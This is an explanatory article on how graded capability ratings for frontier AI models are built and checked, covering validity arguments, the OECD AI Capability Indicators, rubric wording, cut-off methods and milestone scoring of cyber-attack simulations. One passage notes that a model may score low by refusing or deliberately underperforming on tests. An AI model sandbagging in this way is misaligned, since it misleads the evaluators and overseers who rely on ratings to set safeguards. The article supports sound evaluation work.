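# Graded capability ratings for frontier AI models: how they are built, checked and audited

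## What a capability rating is and what it claims

A capability rating places an AI system at one level of an ordered scale, such as "level 3 of 5" or "High", based on what it can do. Developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) use these ratings to decide what safeguards a new model needs. Governments and international bodies use them to follow the technology without reading hundreds of test scores. Most of the theory for judging whether to believe a rating comes from educational and psychological testing, where examiners have long had to defend the grades they give students and job applicants.

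In *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* (2025), for example, the OECD rated the AI systems of the time on nine scales, including language, vision and problem solving. Each scale has five levels, the highest of which represents full human equivalence, and the OECD placed the systems between levels 2 and 3. If the rating for language is 3, what must be true for that rating to be correct?

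For a rating to be right, the systems' answers must have been marked correctly. The OECD's language review sampled half of the field's roughly 40 types of task, so its results have to hold for the other half too. Each level describes what systems do "accurately and consistently", so a system that succeeds only occasionally does not qualify. The answers have to come from skill with language rather than, for example, memory of the test questions. If an education ministry rewrites its curriculum because of the rating, level 3 has to be relevant to classrooms as well as to tests.

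A written scale of this sort is called a capability rubric. A level description sets out what a system must do to earn a given level. The scale is ordinal, which means that its levels are in order but the distances between them are unknown. The step from 2 to 3 may be a much larger advance than the step from 3 to 4. A milestone is a single named achievement that a system either has or has not reached, such as repairing a fault in an unfamiliar program without help. A cut-off is the chosen score or amount of evidence at which a system moves from one level to the next, such as 80 solved tasks out of 100 for level 4. The construct is the capability that the makers of the rubric want to measure. They cannot observe a construct such as language ability directly, so they have to rely on answers to particular questions.

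Reliability is how consistent a rating would be across different raters, tasks or occasions. Validity is how well evidence and reasoning support a stated interpretation and use of the rating. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, illustrate the difference with a bathroom scale that shows 70 kg whoever steps on it. Its readings are perfectly reliable but don't help anyone find out what a person weighs. A valid rating still needs some reliability, because a number that varies at random can't track anything.

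Validity is a property of how a test's scores are interpreted, not of the test itself. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the reference work of the American testing profession, calls the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" incorrect. Truong and Koyejo make the same point about AI benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule). A benchmark may support the claim that model A outscores model B on these 500 multiple-choice questions without supporting the claim that model A reasons better.

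### Four things a level can describe

The OECD's indicators rate what AI systems can do in tests. A tester chooses the tasks, controls the conditions and marks the results.

Other scales rate the tasks, such as ADeLe (short for annotated demand levels), a set of rubrics for rating how much each test question demands of a given ability, such as reasoning or specialist knowledge. Researchers then work out a model's ability from the demand levels at which it begins to fail. A test score means little without the demand levels, because a model that solves 90% of easy tasks may be weaker than one that solves 40% of hard ones.

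A rating of how much work AI has taken over describes a workplace. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, splits AI research and development into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5. At level 2 ("Assists"), a person drives the work and reviews everything. At level 4 ("Leads"), the AI system completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Epoch AI calls these ratings "quite subjective" and presents them as a first attempt.

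The large developers' danger thresholds address risk only indirectly. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, with its levels "High" and "Critical", and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy specify capabilities that would be too dangerous without sufficient safeguards. The usual example is helping people with basic technical training make a biological weapon. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, published by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, explains that some developers' frameworks prescribe safeguards once a model reaches such a threshold, while others require a fresh assessment of the risk that remains with safeguards in place. "High" therefore describes a capability that the developer singled out because of the harm it could lead to. The expected harm also depends on the safeguards, who has access and whether any of those people want to do damage.

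The ratings can differ widely. In a hypothetical example, a software company tests a model called Heron on 100 software bugs, and Heron fixes 82. The company's rubric sets the cut-off for level 4 at 80.

| Subject of the rating | Rating | Reason | What could change it while Heron stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron's performance under test | 4 of 5 | Heron repaired 82 of 100 faults | A different test or cut-off |
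| Difficulty of the test tasks | 3 of 5 for most | Each fault sits in one file and comes with a clear report | Harder faults in the next edition of the test |
| Work that Heron has taken over | 2 of 5 | Company rules make engineers drive the work and check every line | A rule that lets Heron work alone until final approval |
| Risk of serious harm | Low | Heron runs only inside the company, under monitoring | A leak of the model |

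If the company relaxes its rules, Heron's automation rating may rise from 2 to 4 within a week without the model becoming more capable. A much weaker model can earn a 5 for taking over a job as simple as sorting error messages. A rise in the automation rating therefore doesn't show on its own that the model improved, nor does a 4 under test show that engineers have handed over their work. The two ratings use different scales, so subtracting Heron's 2 from its 4 would be meaningless.

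### From a performance to a decision

Anyone who acts on Heron's level 4 rating relies on several claims, each of which depends on the one before. Michael Kane, a measurement theorist, proposed that anyone who interprets a score should write such claims out as an argument and then look for evidence on each. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to his framework, lists four inferences: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and implications.

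Scoring turns what Heron did into a number. An automated checker passed 82 of Heron's repairs. If an engineer reads them and finds that 9 break something the checker didn't test, the score should have been 73, which is below the cut-off.

Generalisation extends that number to other tasks of the same kind. If the company had drawn another 100 faults from the same source, Heron would probably not have repaired exactly 82. For a proportion *p* on *n* independent tasks, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is √(0.82 × 0.18/100), or about 3.8 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about 74% to about 90%, which includes the cut-off. More tasks would narrow the interval, but if the source supplies only one sort of fault, they would not show how well Heron repairs other sorts. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, makes this point about tests of legal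 reasoning, and it also applies to Heron. "Repairs software", "repairs single-file faults" and "recognises faults from well-known public projects" all describe the same 82 successes, and only tasks that the test did not contain could show which description is right.

Extrapolation is the inference from performance on test tasks to performance on real work. Epoch AI objects that benchmarks of AI research leave out much of what the job involves, such as coordinating five projects across a million lines of code with no clear criterion for success. Reynolds cites vendors of legal research tools who skipped this inference. They advertised their tools as free of hallucinations (confident false statements, such as invented citations) because the tools drew their answers from retrieved documents. That design was a reason to hope for accuracy, but the vendors treated it as a measurement. A preregistered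 evaluation by Magesh and colleagues later found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

The last inference leads to a decision. Even if Heron repairs 82% of faults in daily work, the company still has to decide whether to accept its repairs without reading them. That depends on how much harm the other 18% could do, and a wrong colour on a web page does less harm than a wrong dose in a hospital system. In assessments of danger, this inference often depends on an assumption about the bottleneck, the missing skill that holds attackers back. The Frontier Model Forum describes tests of whether a model can supply a skill that experts believe would-be attackers lack, such as laboratory technique. If the model can't, the developer may conclude that the risk is acceptably low. But if the experts have picked the wrong bottleneck, even a flawless test will support a bad decision.

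Kane held that strong evidence for one part of the argument does not compensate for weakness elsewhere. Some rough arithmetic shows how quickly doubt builds up: a reader who gives each of the four inferences a 90% chance of holding, provided the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument about 66% (0.9⁴). Reynolds adds a difficulty that is acute for AI, where developers, customers and outside researchers each study a different piece of the argument. Two inferences may each have good support and still not join up. He writes this as

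Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

where Warr(C) means that inference C has enough support for the use at hand, and C₂ ∘ C₁ means drawing C₁ and then C₂. Suppose a developer shows that its model answers legal questions well, and a law firm shows that its lawyers write good memos with a product built on that model. Both studies may be sound. But the firm tested a different object, the product plus the lawyers, and its result would stand if the benchmark had never existed. The phrase "legal tasks" appears in both studies and makes them look like one argument.

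*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), which applies Kane's account to machine learning, describes a trade-off in which more general inferences need more extensive evidence. The claim "Heron repaired 82 of these 100 faults" needs little beyond correct scoring, whereas "Heron works at the level of a professional engineer" needs much more. The number of inferences can also vary. *The interpretation-use argument* points out that Kane offered his four as examples and told users to choose the ones that their own claim requires. For instance, a rating of how much work AI has taken over doesn't need an inference from test to job if it is based on a company's own records, because those records already describe the workplace. It needs instead an inference from the tasks in the records to all the work that the company does.

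Truong and Koyejo describe a rival to the argument-based account of validity. Denny Borsboom holds that a test is valid for an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. On this view validity is a fact about the world, so people can have excellent evidence for it and still be wrong. If "reasoning" turned out to be a set of unrelated skills, no rubric could validly rate it, however careful the argument for the rubric. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* treats the two accounts as complementary, with Borsboom's concerned with what exists and the argument-based one with what people can know. That seems right for the reader of a published rating, who has only the evidence to go on. Borsboom's requirement is still a useful check on rubrics that give a construct a familiar name but don't define it.

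### Two ways a measure can miss its construct

An assessment can miss part of what it is meant to measure (the construct), or its scores can reflect something else as well. Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), called these failures construct underrepresentation and construct-irrelevant variance, and thought every assessment has both to some extent.

Truong and Koyejo find underrepresentation in tests of "coding ability" that consist only of completing short functions, with no debugging, system design or code review. They attribute this to people building benchmarks from material that is easy to collect and mark. The score may be accurate for everything the test contained, but it can mislead when people extrapolate from it to skills that weren't tested.

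Construct-irrelevant variance, meaning score differences caused by something other than the ability being tested, can make a rating too high or too low. Messick uses the term "irrelevant easiness" for cases where clues in the format, or familiarity with the material, let someone succeed without the ability. Truong and Koyejo imagine a coding benchmark with excellent reliability whose tasks came from a popular tutorial site, and whose top scorers had trained on that site. The benchmark would measure memory of particular solutions, and repeating it would not expose the problem because the models would remember the solutions each time. Irrelevant difficulty lowers scores, as when a history exam marks down pupils who know the history but read slowly. An AI model can also score low because it refuses to answer or deliberately underperforms, and the Frontier Model Forum advises developers to check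 for both before reading a low score as a lack of ability.

Both failures also occur in trials that measure how well people work with AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns of outcome measures that cover only the part of a job that the model makes easier, and of scores that rise because AI makes the writing longer or more fluent. Higher scores in such a trial may not mean that anyone became more capable.

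It is hard to say how common these failures are, partly because so few benchmark makers look for them. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 benchmarks for language models. More than half used a contested definition of the construct or none at all, and slightly less than half had no reported justification or evidence that they measured it. *The Benchmark Trap* concludes that this renders many benchmarks "largely useless". That conclusion is stronger than the count supports, since a benchmark without reported evidence may still measure the right thing. But for a large share of benchmarks, users have no published grounds for thinking that it does.

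Even when a construct has been defined, people can disagree about which influences on the scores are irrelevant. Messick's example is skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of the broader "mathematical power" that American teachers' standards describe. The same problem arises if, say, Heron fails on faults that come with vague, badly written reports. If the construct is repairing code, the reports add irrelevant difficulty, and the company should clean them up before the test. But if the construct is doing a software engineer's job, cleaning them up would remove part of what the test should measure, because making sense of vague reports is part of the work. Readers can't tell from the scores which construct is the right one, so the level descriptions have to specify it.

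## Writing the scale and its level descriptions

Rubric developers must choose a construct, divide it into parts, decide on the number of levels, choose an anchor for them, and write the descriptions. The OECD published its reasons along with its scales, so its choices are easy to follow. According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed the scales. The work took five years and ended with a review by another 25 researchers in late 2024.

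### The construct and its dimensions

The OECD rates AI on nine broad abilities: language; social interaction; problem solving; creativity; metacognition (judging one's own thinking) and critical thinking; knowledge, learning and memory; vision; manipulation of objects; and robotic intelligence. It chose these over work tasks, which many labour economists rate, because a modern economy contains thousands of tasks and most require several skills at once. A minister can read nine ratings quickly, but someone who wants to know whether AI can do a bookkeeper's job has to work out which abilities bookkeeping needs.

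Broad abilities also overlap. The language scale covers knowledge, reasoning and learning, which also appear on other scales, so one weakness can lower several ratings. For example, the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* notes that its experts expected hallucination to be solved at level 5 on the knowledge scale, while the critical evaluation of knowledge appears at level 3 on the metacognition scale. It adds that a later edition may need to harmonise the two scales.

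An ability like language is too broad to rate as a whole, so each scale divides it into dimensions. Language has six: meaning, modality (speech or text, understanding or producing), number of languages, knowledge, reasoning and learning. The dimensions show raters what to look for and reveal differences that a single number hides. For example, the OECD puts both ChatGPT and Sony's robot dog AIBO at level 2 for social interaction, but ChatGPT remembers conversations well and has no body, while AIBO has a body but is worse at solving social problems.

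Raters need a rule for combining six dimensions into one level, and the OECD published two. In the overview chapter, the OECD requires a system to have "most aspects" of a level, consistently and reliably. In the method chapter, the OECD defines a rating to mean that AI can simulate "all aspects" of the ability up to that level, although any one system may lack some of them.

The language rating depends on which rule is used. The OECD's experts placed large language models at the threshold between levels 2 and 3. They saw weak analytical reasoning, hallucination and an inability to learn dynamically, but gave a rating of 3 because the models had most of the other aspects. Under the "all aspects" rule, the rating would drop to 2 unless another kind of system filled those gaps.

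Each rating also goes to the best kind of system in its field. The problem-solving rating of 2 is for older symbolic programs that plan logistics by explicit rules, and the OECD's *From PISA to AI* puts language models at level 1. The creativity rating of 3 is for AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games. The nine ratings together therefore don't describe ChatGPT or any other single system.

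### How many levels, and what to anchor them to

More levels allow finer distinctions, but only if raters can tell neighbouring levels apart. The OECD chose five levels mainly so that people outside the field could understand the scales. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, such as keyword search.

The OECD put the advances that AI had already made in the lower levels and the remaining ones in the upper levels. All nine ratings came out at 2 or 3, which the OECD calls "an indirect consequence of our approach". The ratings don't show that AI is halfway to human ability. If the OECD had divided the past advances into four levels and put the remaining ones in a single level, the same systems would have scored 4.

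Human ability is a natural anchor for a scale that policymakers will use, because they know roughly what people can do. The OECD also points out that human abilities stay fairly fixed, while AI systems quickly outgrow benchmarks. Its project began with human tests because it found that most AI benchmarks covered narrow tasks and often allowed no comparison with people. It asked computer scientists whether AI could answer questions from its survey of adult literacy and numeracy. The OECD reports that expected AI performance in literacy rose between a 2016 pilot and a follow-up in late 2022, in line with progress in the field.

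Deciding which people to compare AI with is difficult. The OECD acknowledges that some of its scales use average people and others use experts. A level 5 vision system sees as well as a human, while a level 5 creative system does things like write an international bestseller, which very few humans manage. A level 3 rating therefore measures progress towards a very different standard in vision than in creativity.

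The earlier *Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., Google DeepMind, 2023) uses percentiles for a more exact comparison with people. It grades AI systems on performance, with thresholds that include the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and on generality, which separates narrow systems, such as chess programs, from general ones. It grades autonomy on a separate scale. The OECD also compares AI with people, but it replaced the single "general" category with nine abilities and the percentiles with descriptions in words. It objects that a standard such as "outperforms 100% of humans" is abstract and hard to measure. That objection is fair, since a percentile is only usable if someone has tested enough people on the same tasks, but the OECD's own descriptions are often hard to measure too.

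Task difficulty is another possible anchor. The OECD's metacognition scale describes what a task demands, without mentioning people or AI. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) introduced ADeLe's 18 rubrics, which also rate task demands. This lets raters grade a task before any system has attempted it. But a policymaker who learns that AI handles "level 3 tasks" still doesn't know how many people can do the same.

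Degree of supervision suits scales of how much work AI has taken over, such as Epoch AI's automation levels, but not scales of capability.

A scale needs room at the top for systems to improve. The OECD notes that AI is often already faster and more accurate than people on level 1 problems, and says that future versions of its scales may cover things people can't do at all. For now, a system that overtook people would stay at level 5. On the social interaction scale, level 5 may be out of reach even for people, because it includes "unlimited, adaptive social memory", which no human has. A system could match any person in conversation and still not reach level 5, which is supposed to represent human equivalence.

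### Can a rater tell level 3 from level 4?

The table below compares fragments of the OECD's descriptions of language levels 3 and 4.

| Dimension | Level 3 | Level 4 | Can a rater tell them apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | "correct meanings" | "interprets context" | Hardly, because the correct meaning often depends on context |
| Knowledge | "multi-corpus knowledge" | "web-scale world knowledge" | Partly, though text from the web is also a collection of many corpora (bodies of text) |
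| Reasoning | "some forms of problem solving, logic and social reasoning" | "complex subject analysis" | No, because a system could do either without the other |
| Modality | "most modalities" | "all modalities" | Yes, given an agreed list of modalities |
| Languages | "a variety of languages" | "a highly diverse set of languages" | Only by the added condition that level 4 includes languages with little training text |
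| Learning | "fine tuning and post-processing" | "Continuous learning" | Yes, if "continuous" has a definition |

Two raters could agree on every fact about GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT when the OECD made its ratings, and still rate it differently because they read the scale differently. One might choose level 4 because the model draws on web-scale knowledge and the OECD lists dialogue, which ChatGPT is best known for, as a typical task for that level. The other might choose level 3 because the model doesn't learn continuously.

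Another problem with the level 4 description of learning is that it combines two conditions, one of which can be met without the other. The OECD writes that continuous learning allows major new versions "without significant architectural changes". But a developer can keep the same architecture and train a new version from scratch, without continuous learning. A rater can't tell from the description whether that system qualifies.

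The raters may also be working from different texts. The OECD shortens the level 3 description in its overview table and changes "some forms" of reasoning to "advanced logical and social reasoning ability", which is a stricter requirement. Its experts also counted the language models' inability to learn dynamically against them, even though the full level 3 description mentions only fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and post-processing.

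Vague words cause similar trouble on the OECD's manipulation scale. Robots at level 2 cope with "low to moderate clutter", those at level 3 with "moderately cluttered environments" and those at level 4 with "significant clutter", so a robot that works on a moderately cluttered kitchen table fits both 2 and 3. The example tasks are more helpful, because putting toy blocks in a container (level 2), setting a table (level 3) and unloading a dishwasher (level 4) are easy to tell apart.

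An example task helps only if it requires the ability that the level describes. Text classification is a typical task for language level 3, but a simple spam filter can classify text with almost none of the level's other abilities. Raters may also give the example too much weight, and developers can train for it. Several varied examples are safer than one, and including a task that nearly qualifies but belongs one level down also helps.

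The levels also have to be in the right order for the systems they rate, and an order that seems obvious for people or older AI systems can be wrong for new ones. On the OECD's problem-solving scale, problems in everyday language appear at level 3, above problems in technical notation. That made sense for symbolic programs, which needed someone to translate problems into formal terms. Language models handle everyday wording easily. The OECD found that they met this part of level 3 but were nearer level 1 in the kinds of problems they could solve.

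The example tasks for metacognition look out of order too. In the OECD's level 5 example, an assistant has to find a file whose name refers to an eclipse and email it to Jason. At level 1, a robot has to say how long it will take to cook vichyssoise for lactose-intolerant guests, which involves judging whether it can replace the cream, get the ingredients and cook with the tools in the kitchen. Many people would expect the soup task to be harder for an AI system. Evaluators could test the order by running several systems on tasks from every level and counting how often a system passes one level but fails the level below. If this happens often, the scale probably mixes two abilities that need separate ratings.

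A rating means little without a date and a list of the tools the system had. The OECD dates all its ratings November 2024, but its language descriptions don't specify whether a system may search the web, run code or use other software. Level 5 includes "real-time world knowledge". A chatbot needs web search to look up this morning's news, so whether it meets that part of level 5 depends on the tester's settings.

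### Review and updates

The reviewers identified some of these problems. The OECD's list of limitations includes inconsistent human baselines, overlapping abilities and poor coverage of systems made up of several AI agents. It also includes a shortage of tests for social interaction and creativity, which have no formal assessments, while language and vision have decades of benchmarks. The OECD responded by labelling the scales a beta version, letting experts fill the gaps with their own judgement, and promising more consistent baselines, new tests and regular updates. It also opened an online repository where researchers can submit benchmarks.

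Expert judgement is a reasonable stopgap, but the gaps in benchmark coverage are largest at the levels that matter most for the future. For robotic manipulation, the OECD found 11 benchmark tasks but no benchmark that covers level 4 or 5 comprehensively, so it has no standard test to show that a robot has reached level 4.

In a separate technical report, the OECD responds to early feedback and includes a draft scale for consciousness that it left out of the release. *OECD AI Capability Indicators Technical Report* (Bortolaso, 2025), a summary on a European Union website, counts consciousness as a tenth indicator, so readers may see either nine or ten scales cited. A consciousness scale would be especially hard to use. Testers can watch a system solve a problem or pick up a cup, but it's unclear what behaviour, if any, would show that it is conscious.

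The OECD planned to publish new ratings at the beginning of 2026 and to launch an expert panel that year, with monthly surveys on abilities that public benchmarks don't cover. In early 2026, its *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* still described the indicators as a beta version and listed updating them as a priority for the year. By June, the project's web page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, featured a new measure of how exposed occupations are to AI but mentioned neither new ratings nor a panel, though both may exist. Without clear evidence of an update, users should treat the published ratings as a description of AI in November 2024.

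The age of the ratings matters because people use them. For the new measure, the OECD (2026) compares "current AI capabilities" with what each occupation requires. If those capabilities are the 2024 ratings, they leave out systems such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, which work through a problem in steps before answering. The OECD had said it would rate these systems in the next edition. They would be most likely to change the result in problem solving, because the OECD had marked language models down there for being brittle.

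### Rewriting a faulty description

Suppose that the company testing Heron, the hypothetical model from the previous section, describes level 4 like this:

> The model reliably repairs most software faults with little supervision.

A model can have only one of the two qualities described, skill at repairing faults and freedom from supervision, as Heron did, and a rater would then have no right answer. The company should move supervision to its automation scale and shorten this description to "The model reliably repairs most software faults."

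"Software faults" covers everything from a misspelt button label to a data leak that appears once a month. The company wants level 4 to mean repairs that take some investigation, so it limits the level to faults where the report describes only the symptom and the repair involves several files.

"Most" could mean 51% or 95%. The company already uses a cut-off of 80 out of 100, so it writes that number into the description. "Reliably" could mean that Heron succeeds on many different faults or that it succeeds every time it tries the same one. The company means both, so a fault counts only if Heron repairs it in each of three separate attempts. A repair has to pass tests that Heron hasn't seen, and an engineer has to confirm that it breaks nothing else.

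The description also includes the test conditions. Heron gets a code editor, the company's usual tests and two hours per attempt, but no internet access. The date and exact version of Heron go in the record of each rating instead, because they can change between ratings while the description stays the same.

The company then compares the new description with the levels on either side. It keeps the conditions and the cut-off the same throughout and changes only the faults. At level 3 each fault sits in one file and has a clear report, and at level 5 the cause lies in the way several programs interact. It adds an example task, gives the draft to two engineers, and has them rate the same test records separately. Wherever they disagree, it asks which words they read differently and revises those. The result is:

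> **Level 4.** The model repairs at least 80 of 100 faults whose reports describe only the symptom and whose repairs involve several files. It has a code editor, the usual tests and two hours per attempt, but no internet access. A fault counts as repaired if, in all three separate attempts, the repair passes unseen tests and an engineer finds that it breaks nothing else. For example, customers report that some payments fail, and the cause is a leap-year error that affects both the calendar and the billing code.

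The new version is longer and covers less. For instance, it leaves out whether Heron can tell which of 50 reported faults is most urgent. If the company cares about that, it needs another dimension with its own test, because adding a phrase about "good judgement" would make the description vague again. A scale as broad as the OECD's language scale would need several such descriptions for every level, which would make it much harder for the public to read. The OECD could keep its short descriptions for the public and give raters a detailed version, provided that both require the same performance at each level.

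The rewrite also changes Heron's rating. Heron repaired 82 single-file faults with clear reports, which can now support level 3 at most, and only if it can repeat at least 80 of those repairs in three attempts out of three. The company still needs other evidence to decide whether the cut-off should be 80 rather than 70 or 90, because the new wording gives no basis for that choice.

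## Setting cut-offs: from test results to a level

Someone has to decide how much success is enough for a level, whether testers read the level off a curve of results or ask experts how well a model that barely qualifies for it would do.

### Reading a level off a curve

Irregular, a security company that tests frontier models, has a method for turning cyber test results into one number. The method, described in *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, starts with tasks sorted by difficulty. Testers run each task several times, because AI systems perform inconsistently, and calculate the percentage of successful attempts at each difficulty. They plot these percentages as a curve, which usually starts near 100% for easy tasks, drops through a middle range and ends near zero. The model's level is the difficulty at which the curve crosses a success rate the testers chose before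 the test, such as 10%.

Suppose a model succeeds on 98%, 85%, 45%, 14% and 2% of attempts at difficulties 1 to 5. If the testers join these points with straight lines, the success rate falls to 10% at a difficulty of 4 + (14 − 10)/(14 − 2), or about 4.3. It falls to 50% at about 2.9 and to 80% at about 2.1, so the same results could put the model at level 4 or level 2, depending on which cut-off the testers choose.

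The success rate required for a level should depend on what people will use the rating for. A company that wants to leave a model unattended needs it to succeed nearly every time. An attacker may be content with 10%, because ten independent tries at that rate give a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). But an average of 10% can also mean that the model always solves one task in ten and never solves the others, so trying again doesn't help. Testers need to keep the results for each task to tell these cases apart.

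The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, uses a much higher success rate for one of its measures. The main measure in its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that was a task that takes a human expert 16 minutes. This figure is not directly comparable with a level based on Irregular's 10%, because it reflects reliable performance rather than occasional success.

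Someone also has to rank the tasks by difficulty. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes a scale from 0 to 10, on which a newcomer to security research can solve tasks up to 3.9 and tasks from 7 to 8.9 require an expert. The scale measures difficulty for people because, as Irregular points out, difficulty for AI models is a less established idea. AISI finds that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, but has little trouble with others that people find hard. With enough tasks like that, the curve could fall, rise and fall again, crossing the chosen rate more than once, and the method would then give no single level.

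Irregular treats a model's level in a skill as only one input to a judgement of risk, because most threats require a combination of skills and more than one combination may be enough. A model that can only write deceptive emails can't attack a large company's network by itself, but a few basic technical skills would greatly increase the risk. A level that is harmless in one skill may therefore be worrying if the model has also reached a certain level in another.

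### Asking judges about a borderline candidate

Irregular offers 10% as an example and leaves the choice to the tester. Examiners in education have worked on this choice for decades. *Setting Passing Scores* (Cizek, 1996) quotes Kane's distinction between a performance standard, the lowest level of performance adequate for some purpose, and a passing score, a point on the test's scale. *Setting Cut-Scores* (Ricker, 2006) describes setting the standard as making policy and setting the score as carrying it out. For the company that tests Heron, the description of level 4 is the standard, and 80 out of 100 is the passing score.

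The best-known way to get from one to the other is the Angoff method, which the American psychologist William Angoff proposed in 1971. Judges picture a candidate who would only just meet the standard and estimate, for each question, the probability that this candidate would answer correctly. (Angoff put this version in a footnote. In his main text, judges simply decided yes or no.) The sum of one judge's estimates is the score which that judge expects from the borderline candidate. The cut-off is the average of these sums:

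C = (1/J) Σⱼ Σᵢ pᵢⱼ

where J is the number of judges and pᵢⱼ is judge j's estimate for task i.

The company could ask three engineers to picture a model that barely deserves level 4 and give them five faults from the test.

| Fault | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
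| 5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Sum | 3.9 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 3.4 |

The cut-off is 3.4 faults out of 5, or 68%. Only whole faults count, so a model would need to repair 4 on this short test. On a test of 100 faults with the same mix, it would need to repair 68, well below the company's 80. The company may still keep 80 if wrongly trusting a model would be worse for it than wrongly rejecting one. Cizek stresses that a panel only recommends a cut-off, and that whoever is responsible for the decision has to approve, adjust or reject it.

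The judges' cut-offs run from 58% to 78%, so a model that repaired 70% of the faults would reach level 4 by B's and C's cut-offs but not by A's. Ricker uses the standard deviation among judges, here 0.5 faults or 10 percentage points, as the error of the cut-off. The usual formula for the error of an average divides this by the square root of the number of judges, which gives about 6 points. That formula assumes the judges were a random and independent sample, and Cizek notes that real panels often aren't.

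Organisers often add a round so that judges can compare their estimates, and many also show them how real candidates did on each question. Both changes tend to bring judges closer together. In Cizek's example with 13 judges and 10 questions, the cut-offs ranged from 57% to 82% after the first round and from 63% to 79% after the second, while the average moved only from 72.6% to 73.8%. Ricker sees a conundrum here, because judges who agree after a discussion may no longer be reporting what they themselves expect of a borderline candidate.

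A more basic objection is that judges may be unable to form a picture of the borderline student and keep to it. In 1993 a report for the National Academy of Education called the version of the method used in the American national school assessment "fundamentally flawed", partly because judges seemed unable to do this. Cizek wrote three years later that researchers had done little to test this claim. In the method's favour, Ricker cites studies in which different panels gave similar estimates for the same questions in different years. This is evidence that the estimates are reliable, but the panels could still share the same mistaken picture.

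The objection seems stronger for AI because few engineers have seen many models that only just qualify for level 4, whereas teachers have seen many borderline students. The engineers may instead picture a mediocre engineer, whose strengths and weaknesses differ from a model's.

The company could start from real models instead. In what examiners call the contrasting groups method, judges sort candidates into competent and not competent, and the test maker looks for the score that best separates the two groups. One common choice is the score at which judges consider half the candidates competent. The company could have its engineers review the everyday work of a dozen earlier models, sort the models into the two groups, and compare their test scores. The engineers would be judging work they had seen, though they could still misjudge it. A dozen models is also a small sample, especially if several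 are versions of the same model.

According to Cizek, no method finds a "true" cut-off, and standard setting means properly following a rational set of rules. Glass had called cut-offs "either blatantly arbitrary" or the result of arbitrary premises in 1978. Cizek's answer resembles the legal idea of due process. People can't avoid the judgement, but they can make it openly and apply it consistently. Doing so would improve AI ratings, where a developer can publish a level without explaining how it chose the cut-off.

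For scores close to the cut-off, Ricker suggests a region of indecision, one standard error wide, in which candidates take another test. Heron's original score of 82% had a standard error of 3.8 points, so it fell inside that region. The same score on a test of 400 faults would have a standard error of 1.9 points and fall just outside it. Retesting is easier with models than with students, because a model doesn't get tired and the company can stop it from remembering the first test.

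### Partial credit and unequal steps

Many tests for AI agents consist of one task with many steps. If testers record only whether the model finished, they learn little from an attempt that failed near the end. Milestone scoring gives credit for each step or intermediate goal the model completes.

AISI counts the steps a model completes in a simulated 32-step attack on a company's computer network, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the simulation, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. If AISI had counted only finished attempts, Opus 4.6 would have scored zero, the same as a model that couldn't complete the first step.

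Most of the gap between the averages for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 comes from the three attempts that Mythos Preview finished. Its ten attempts averaged 22 steps, or about 220 in total. The three finished attempts account for 96 of those steps, which leaves about 124 for the other seven, or about 18 each. That is only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. The number of finished attempts is therefore worth publishing alongside the average number of steps.

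It is tempting to read 22 out of 32 as 69% of the ability needed for the attack. That would be right only if every step were equally hard. Irregular used its 0-to-10 scale to rate the steps of a different, ten-step attack scenario, and their scores ranged from 0.8 to 3.4. Each extra point on this scale stands for a multiplied difficulty rather than an added one. Irregular combines the steps with the formula

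S = P/5 + ln(Σ e^sᵢ − (n − 1))

where sᵢ is the score of step i, n is the number of steps, and P is a separate score for planning the whole operation. Because each step enters as e to the power of its score, the hardest step counts about 13 times as much as the easiest (e^2.6). A model that completes five easy steps has not done half the work of a model that completes ten.

The whole scenario scores 5.4, which Irregular classes as medium, although each individual step falls in the easy range. Planning accounts for 0.84 points of the difference (4.2 divided by 5), and the rest comes from having to complete all the steps. A model could do each step on its own and still fail to do them in a row. If it has an independent 95% chance of completing each of 32 steps, it finishes all of them only 19% of the time (0.95³²).

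A model that gets stuck on an early step is also never tested on the later ones. In April, Mythos Preview failed AISI's second simulation, which focuses on industrial control systems, but it got stuck on the ordinary office computers that came before them. AISI therefore warned that the failure didn't necessarily show weakness with industrial systems. To test the later steps, testers can start some attempts partway through.

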